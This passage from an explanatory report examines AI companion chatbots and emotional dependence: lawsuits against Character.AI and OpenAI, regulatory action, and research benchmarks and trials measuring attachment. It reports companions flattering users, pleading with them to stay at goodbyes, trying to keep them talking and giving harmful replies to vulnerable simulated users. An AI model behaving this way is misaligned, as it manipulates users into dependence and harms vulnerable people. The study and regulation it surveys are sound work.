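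The court treated Character.AI as a product where a claim arises from defects in the app, but not where it arises from the "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and human mannerisms such as "Uhm" and dots that imitate typing. Only the mannerisms have much to do with attachment, and they are also the hardest to separate from expression. Goldman thinks the distinction fails because nobody can describe such a defect without describing what the app communicates. This objection is strong against a claim about a character's affectionate tone, but weaker against a claim about timing, such as a rule that sends a plea to stay whenever a user says goodbye.

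The companies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the entire suit. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* summarises their case: courts have consistently dismissed claims that speech in the media led a minor to suicide, and users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. The court agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But at this stage it was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. The court left open whether the output is protected.

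*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis cursory. Goldman thinks it is plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech, and faults the court for ignoring an Illinois ruling that rejected similar addiction claims against the game platform Roblox. The Illinois judge thought "addictive" was just another way of describing a game that draws players in.

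No higher court resolved the disagreement in this case. The parties settled in January 2026, and theirs was one of five settlements with families that month, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* describes his parents' suit as apparently the first attempt to hold a chatbot's maker liable like the maker of a faulty household product, though Garcia had sued earlier over a companion app.

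OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blames his misuse of the service.

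The hundred referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI's crisis safeguard worked as designed, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. A plaintiff would need that kind of evidence to show that a company failed to act on visible warning signs.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped Raine's case with others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in all. Many concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people who died in the first eight cases, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The family of the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, blames the change to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods'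 *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October that accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to create dependency. Two days before the group announced them, eight state attorneys general sued the company separately, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August.

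| Case | Person harmed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Boy of 14, who died | Settled in January 2026 without a trial |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Boy of 16, who died | Grouped with other suits in San Francisco for pretrial work |
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | Man of 23, who died | The same |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause it for a related state case |
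| Habib, Hill and Works v. OpenAI | Boy of 15, who died; two people who report psychosis | Filed in October 2026 and expected to join the San Francisco group |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | The states' residents | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

The April ruling in Lyons did not address liability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge doubted the state case about the death of Soelberg's mother would resolve the claims about his own death. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the speech question has also come up again, with the widow of a man killed at Florida State University asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

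### What regulators have acted on

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test AI companions' effects on children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

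According to Mills, three organisations sent the FTC a complaint in January 2025 against Luka, the maker of Replika. They alleged fake testimonials, manipulative prompts to buy upgrades, and design choices that exploited vulnerable users. The last allegation is close to a claim that Replika fostered emotional dependence, but anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency need not act on it.

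In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for inadequate age checks, the lack of a proper legal basis for processing users' data, and poor transparency about how it used that data. None of these grounds depends on whether anyone became attached to the companion, though people sometimes cite the fine as a penalty for emotional manipulation. Luka could correct all three problems without changing how the companion behaves.

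### When every message was acceptable and the user was an adult

Suppose a 40-year-old man talks to his AI companion every evening and, over two years, lets his last two friendships lapse. He would struggle to win a lawsuit over this, because he was never in crisis, he knew he was talking to software, and each message would pass any filter.

A user who sued over emotional dependence would probably lose under most of the usual legal theories. If he knew of the risk, that can defeat a claim for failure to warn, although he might answer that he never knew how the provider had tuned the companion. A misrepresentation claim requires a false statement, and a companion's "I want to say one more thing" is not one. Courts also seldom award negligence damages for loneliness or lost evenings without some further injury.

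Defective design is his best theory, because it concerns the whole product. *Social media giants must stand trial* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the closest parallel, a Los Angeles judge's ruling that left juries to decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people. Such a claim need not depend on any single harmful post. But that ruling concerned young users, and the adults' cases against OpenAI don't provide an equivalent for adults, because those plaintiffs mostly allege harmful messages, such as replies that endorsed suicidal thoughts or delusions.

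He would also have to prove that the design caused his dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth raised the share of people with the warning sign of dependency from about 21% to about 25%. If someone showed the sign with a warm model, the chance that warmth caused it is therefore roughly one in six, and a civil court requires more than one in two. To win, he would need evidence about his own case, such as logs in which he repeatedly tried to leave and the companion drew him back, or company records showing that staff knew this was happening and kept the feature.

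A regulator would avoid this obstacle, because it can count the extra cases across all users without showing which ones the design caused. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A small harm to very many people can count as substantial. Clinging goodbyes might well meet this test, since they keep people in conversations they have just said they want to leave, without adding to their enjoyment. The provider would argue that users can avoid the harm by closing the app. The FTC would find it much harder to show that ordinary warmth is unfair, because people like it.

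So the provider would probably not owe this man damages for offering a companion he enjoyed, even if he would have been better off without it. That could change if he wrote that he had tried to stop six times and could not. The court in Garcia held that a company that creates a foreseeable risk must lessen it or take sufficient precautions. If the provider read his message, or its software flagged it, and it kept sending him evening notifications, it would struggle to argue that it had done either.

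## Can the safety of a relationship be tested?

A provider can fairly be blamed for a harm only if it had some way to foresee it. Developers usually look for harms before release by sending a model a fixed list of prompts and grading each reply. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but like a message filter, it misses harm that builds up over many messages that are each acceptable. The results can also be misleading, because a model's reply to an ordinary message may depend on what the user confided earlier.

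In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier conversation changes a model's replies. They had one model play users who opened up at a set pace, from public facts to emotional vulnerability, then sent the same messages to the model under test after different histories. Across four models and 26 measures, the replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%). The histories most often affected whether the model accepted the user's own account. After a conversation that had deepened gradually, Qwen3-32B praised one user's focus on work and climbing as a smart way to manage energy. After a conversation that had been intimate from the start, it called the same habits a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

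Personal disclosures could also affect the model's replies after the conversation had moved on. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then spent several turns on schedules. When the user mentioned looking for a project document, the model gave advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. Some people would find that attentive and others intrusive, but the researchers did not ask users how they saw it. Since 86% of the comparisons showed no difference, developers can still learn a good deal from testing single prompts. But each history was a single conversation, so the experiment does not show how months of conversations would affect the replies.

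### Scoring how companion-like a reply is

A rubric lists behaviours that might encourage attachment, and a grader, usually another AI model, scores each reply against it. Kirk and colleagues used such a rubric to find that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21) among models released from 2023 to 2025. They sent 100 prompts to each of the 100 models and had GPT-4.1 score one reply to each prompt from 1 to 10.

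One unit of the steering vector from their trial raised scores by 2.39 points, so a year's rise corresponds to about 0.4 units. The trial's warm and cold groups were 1.5 units apart on average, a difference that made people six points sadder when the week's conversations ended. The industry moved roughly a quarter of that distance each year. The effect of warmth was not linear, so this doesn't mean that each year's models add a quarter of the sadness. The measurement also stops in 2025, and it used one grader and one reply per prompt.

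In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) examine how a model responds when the user is the one seeking closeness. They started from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with ChatGPT and other companions, and drew up 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. A model rated each reply low, medium or high on eight traits. Four of these reinforce companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by pointing the user to other people or declining a human role.

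All four models tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, with Gemma-3 doing so most and Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they described grief or loneliness. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with those vulnerable users, a difference that a single total score would have hidden.

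Kwok and colleagues have since used INTIMA's traits and two other benchmarks to compare eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people giving emotional support in recorded chats. All eight models scored higher than the human supporters on agreement, by 0.40 to 1.19 points, and on attempts to keep the user talking, by 0.11 to 1.21 points. A point is presumably one step on INTIMA's scale, such as from low to medium. The models also tended to keep reassuring users who had moved on to practical matters, while a human supporter in one example asked what the test score was.

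These scores measure the content of replies, not their effect on users. A follow-up question counts as an attempt to keep the user talking even if a good friend would have asked it. Longer replies are also more likely to show any trait, so a developer could raise its model's boundary score by adding a sentence about being an AI to every reply. There is little evidence that such reminders weaken attachment, so adding them might not protect users even if the score improves.

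### Simulated users over many sessions

Researchers can also use simulated users to test a longer relationship without putting a person at risk. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) did this on Replika itself, so they tested the finished product with its memory and instructions. They created nine characters with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, and a clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions. Each character spent 40 exchanges getting to know Replika before raising risky subjects, and a second model checked that the simulated user stayed in character.

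In 1,674 exchanges, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when characters with eating disorders described compensating for what they had eaten. Researchers chose these scenarios because they were dangerous, so ordinary users would get harmful replies much less often. The results are most useful for showing a provider which situations to examine. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity or care and almost never disapproval, even when a friend might have objected.

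Clinicians can write the scenarios too. Axios reports that the company Mpathic tested six leading models with 300 suicide-related role plays by 50 licensed clinicians. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. Each role play lasted only 10 to 15 turns, so even the slow build-up happened within a single short conversation.

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further by simulating 432 relationships of 30 days each, with users aged 3 to 29. One model wrote each day's events and another played the user. Software tracked aspects of the user's state, such as separation anxiety, as numbers that it updated after each day's chat. A judge scored the companion's conduct from 0 (unsafe) to 4 (safe).

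The six companion models averaged about 3.1 on preventing dangerous behaviour but 2.8 on emotional dependence. Two of the lowest scores involved young adults: 1.9 for supporting their independence and 2.1 for connecting them with other people. On intimacy with teenagers, all six models did worse with a moderately vulnerable user than with a highly vulnerable or a stable one. The researchers suggest that obvious distress triggers safeguards, but a teenager slowly testing the limits does not.

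Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overstate safety and that an estimate settles only after about 20 days, or 140 turns. The evidence for this is weaker. They found that by day 30, 47% of relationships had an average score at least as high as their first-day score. But if scores had only fluctuated, without declining, about half would still have averaged below their first-day score, because some first days are unusually good. A better analysis would compare the average of the first five days with that of the last five.

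The larger problem is that a simulated child becomes dependent only in the way its designers specified. In this system, each psychological variable runs from 0 to 1 and can change by up to 0.2 a day, so a child's craving for attachment could go from 0 to 1 in five days. No one knows how closely this resembles the way a real child changes. Simulations can show how a companion treats a user who already seems dependent, but not how many users will become dependent.

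### Staged trials with real users

Only tests with real people can show whether a companion changes them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good model for testing this carefully because it increased exposure in stages. First, 297 people rated conversations at different levels of warmth, including levels more extreme than those in the main trial. The researchers then narrowed the range before anyone began a month of conversations with the model.

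The harm-reporting button ended the session and alerted the team. Participants also received weekly debriefs and, after the last session, an explanation of the research and information about relationships with AI. At the end, 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. This suggests that the team treated them well, but it is little evidence about dependence, since people can enjoy something they find hard to give up.

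A short trial can miss harm that appears later. *Beyond Her* (2026) combined two studies of people using role-play companions and found that short-term emotional relief could mask later deterioration. Risky behaviour also fluctuated more among vulnerable users, so a single survey might miss it. In longer studies, researchers must decide how to count people who leave. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero, then repeated the analysis without them and got consistent results. A provider that studied only its current customers would miss everyone who had quit, whether happily or because they were struggling.

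A trial must also be large enough to detect small differences in harm. If 1% of users became dependent on the old companion and 2% on the new one, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large provider could recruit that many, but a start-up with 5,000 users could not.

### What OpenAI measures before and after release

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on emotional attachment of any developer covered here. It estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that the user figure amounts to 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. OpenAI's definition aims to separate healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But its classifier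 analyzes only conversations, so it can miss users who have stopped calling their friends and never mention it.

OpenAI also tests models for replies that encourage unhealthy reliance. The table uses scores from the company's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and its measurements in live use.

| Model | Test score for emotional reliance | Live use, compared with the model before |
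|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 68.8% | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 98.6% | About 80% fewer poor replies |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | Worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 78.5% | Better, with high confidence |

The test and the live measurement gave opposite results for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both may be right, because the test uses very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, while live measurement reflects what people usually write. A provider that relied on only one of them would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other kind of conversation.

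GPT-5.1 Instant failed 5.5% of the emotional reliance test, about four times the October model's 1.4%. OpenAI called this a slight regression, released the model and said it was investigating. So although emotional reliance had been added to the standard tests, a worse result did not delay this release.

The scores also depend on who grades the replies. In October, clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so a model can score 98% against one written standard while experts disagree about whether many of its replies are good.

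OpenAI added its first dedicated tests for under-18s in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance. The company warns that the test cases are deliberately hard and do not show how often problems occur in normal use. It trains the model to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

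Measuring that frequency requires a very large number of users. To detect a rise in heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.20% of users, a provider would need to compare two versions with about 110,000 people on each. OpenAI could do this within a day, but few companion apps have enough users to do it.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose 1% of a provider's million users are dependent, and the provider wants to find out which ones. Its detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of dependent users, and 95% specificity, meaning it leaves 95% of the rest unflagged.

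| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

As with switching models in a crisis, false alarms outnumber correct ones because the problem is rare. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 people flagged, or 15%, are dependent. If only 0.15% of users were dependent, that share would fall below 3%. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease.

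Waiting for a repeated sign would reduce false alarms. If the provider acted only on users flagged in two separate weeks, and the errors were independent, it would correctly flag 8,100 people and wrongly flag 2,475, so about 77% of the flags would be correct. In practice, the errors would often repeat. For example, a woman who writes romantic fiction with her companion might trigger the detector every week without being dependent on the companion.

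Small errors in measuring the detector's accuracy also distort the published totals. A company can estimate how common dependence is by subtracting the false alarms it expects from the alarms it gets. In the example, 5.85% of users are flagged. If the company believed the detector's specificity was 96% when it was actually 95%, it would conclude that 2.2% of its users were dependent, more than double the true figure. Year-to-year changes in such numbers may therefore reflect changes in the detector more than changes in how many users are dependent.

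### What a provider may do with a flag

When 49,500 people are flagged wrongly and 9,000 rightly, a response has to help each dependent user at least 5.5 times as much as it harms each person flagged wrongly. Locking accounts or phoning relatives would not meet that standard. Neither would making the companion suddenly cold, since saying goodbye to the coldest model made some people in the UK trial feel worse.

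Gentler changes could pass. The provider could stop sending notifications that invite the user back, let her leave without a plea to stay, and have the companion take more interest in her plans with other people. A wrongly flagged user would lose very little from these changes. They would also be good defaults for everyone, and a provider that made them defaults would not need to identify dependent users first. A flag is more useful for offers that would annoy most people, such as privately asking a user whether she wants help cutting down.

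Passive offers of help may not be enough for someone in danger. Platformer notes that users can easily ignore crisis messages. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that a button connecting people to a hotline or an emergency contact might work better than asking them to switch to the phone app. The user should choose the emergency contact in advance, and she should be the one to press the button unless her life is at risk.

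Monitoring users for dependence intrudes on their privacy even when the provider does nothing with the results. To find 9,000 people, it has to analyse the private conversations of a million. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions automatically, without staff reading them, and surveyed users separately. But a list of dependent users produced this way would still be dangerous, because a marketing team could use it to find the customers least likely to cancel.

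A provider can reduce the risk by starting with less intimate information. Counting how often the ten-year-old opens the app, for example, reveals less than reading what she says about her mother. The provider could analyse the text only after the pattern of use had changed, and limit storage and access as strictly as for the notes in a safety store. It could check the detector by comparing its flags with volunteers' answers to a questionnaire.

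### Could today's tests satisfy the law?

California's SB 1119 (September 2026) builds on SB 243 and restores the independent audits that legislators had removed from that law. The Senate had passed an earlier version 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). According to the digest published by CalMatters, from 1 July 2027 operators must carry out and document a comprehensive assessment of the risks to children before making a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in the state.

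GovBuddy's *SB 1119* describes the assessment as annual and says it must consider how likely harm is. An operator that did one before every major release and at least once a year would satisfy either reading. The audit reports are confidential, so parents could not use them to compare products.

China's Interim Measures require a safety assessment when a service launches, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The later assessment is valuable because the provider can examine real usage. But the threshold is high for a harm like dependence. If 1% of users become dependent, a service just under the monthly threshold could have nearly 1,000 dependent users. In the EU, the proposed KIDS Act would have providers assess and then monitor the risks to minors.

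| Duty | Tests that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| California: assessment before release | Rubrics and simulated children | How likely a real child is to be harmed |
| China: assessment at launch | Rubrics and simulated users | Whether people will become dependent |
| China: assessment as the service grows | Monitoring and user surveys | How often the detector is wrong |
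| KIDS Act proposal: assessment and monitoring | A trial that varies the design, then monitoring | Whether results from adults apply to minors |

Providers could use existing tests to complete the paperwork for all of these. They can show that a companion does not ask a child to keep secrets, that it responds well to a simulated crisis at message 500, and that an update has not made it clingier. They could also include a comparison of the old and new characters using persona vectors, and the four-factor check for disruptions. But no provider can yet show the probability that a given design will make a child dependent, and a rule about "likely" harm depends on that probability.

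Regulators could narrow that gap without experimenting on children. They could require a provider to test several versions of a companion on both simulated adults and consenting real ones, and check whether both tests rank the versions in the same order. Matching rankings would justify more trust, though not full trust, in tests on simulated children. If the rankings differed, an auditor should say that a good score in simulation is weak grounds for releasing a companion to ten-year-olds.
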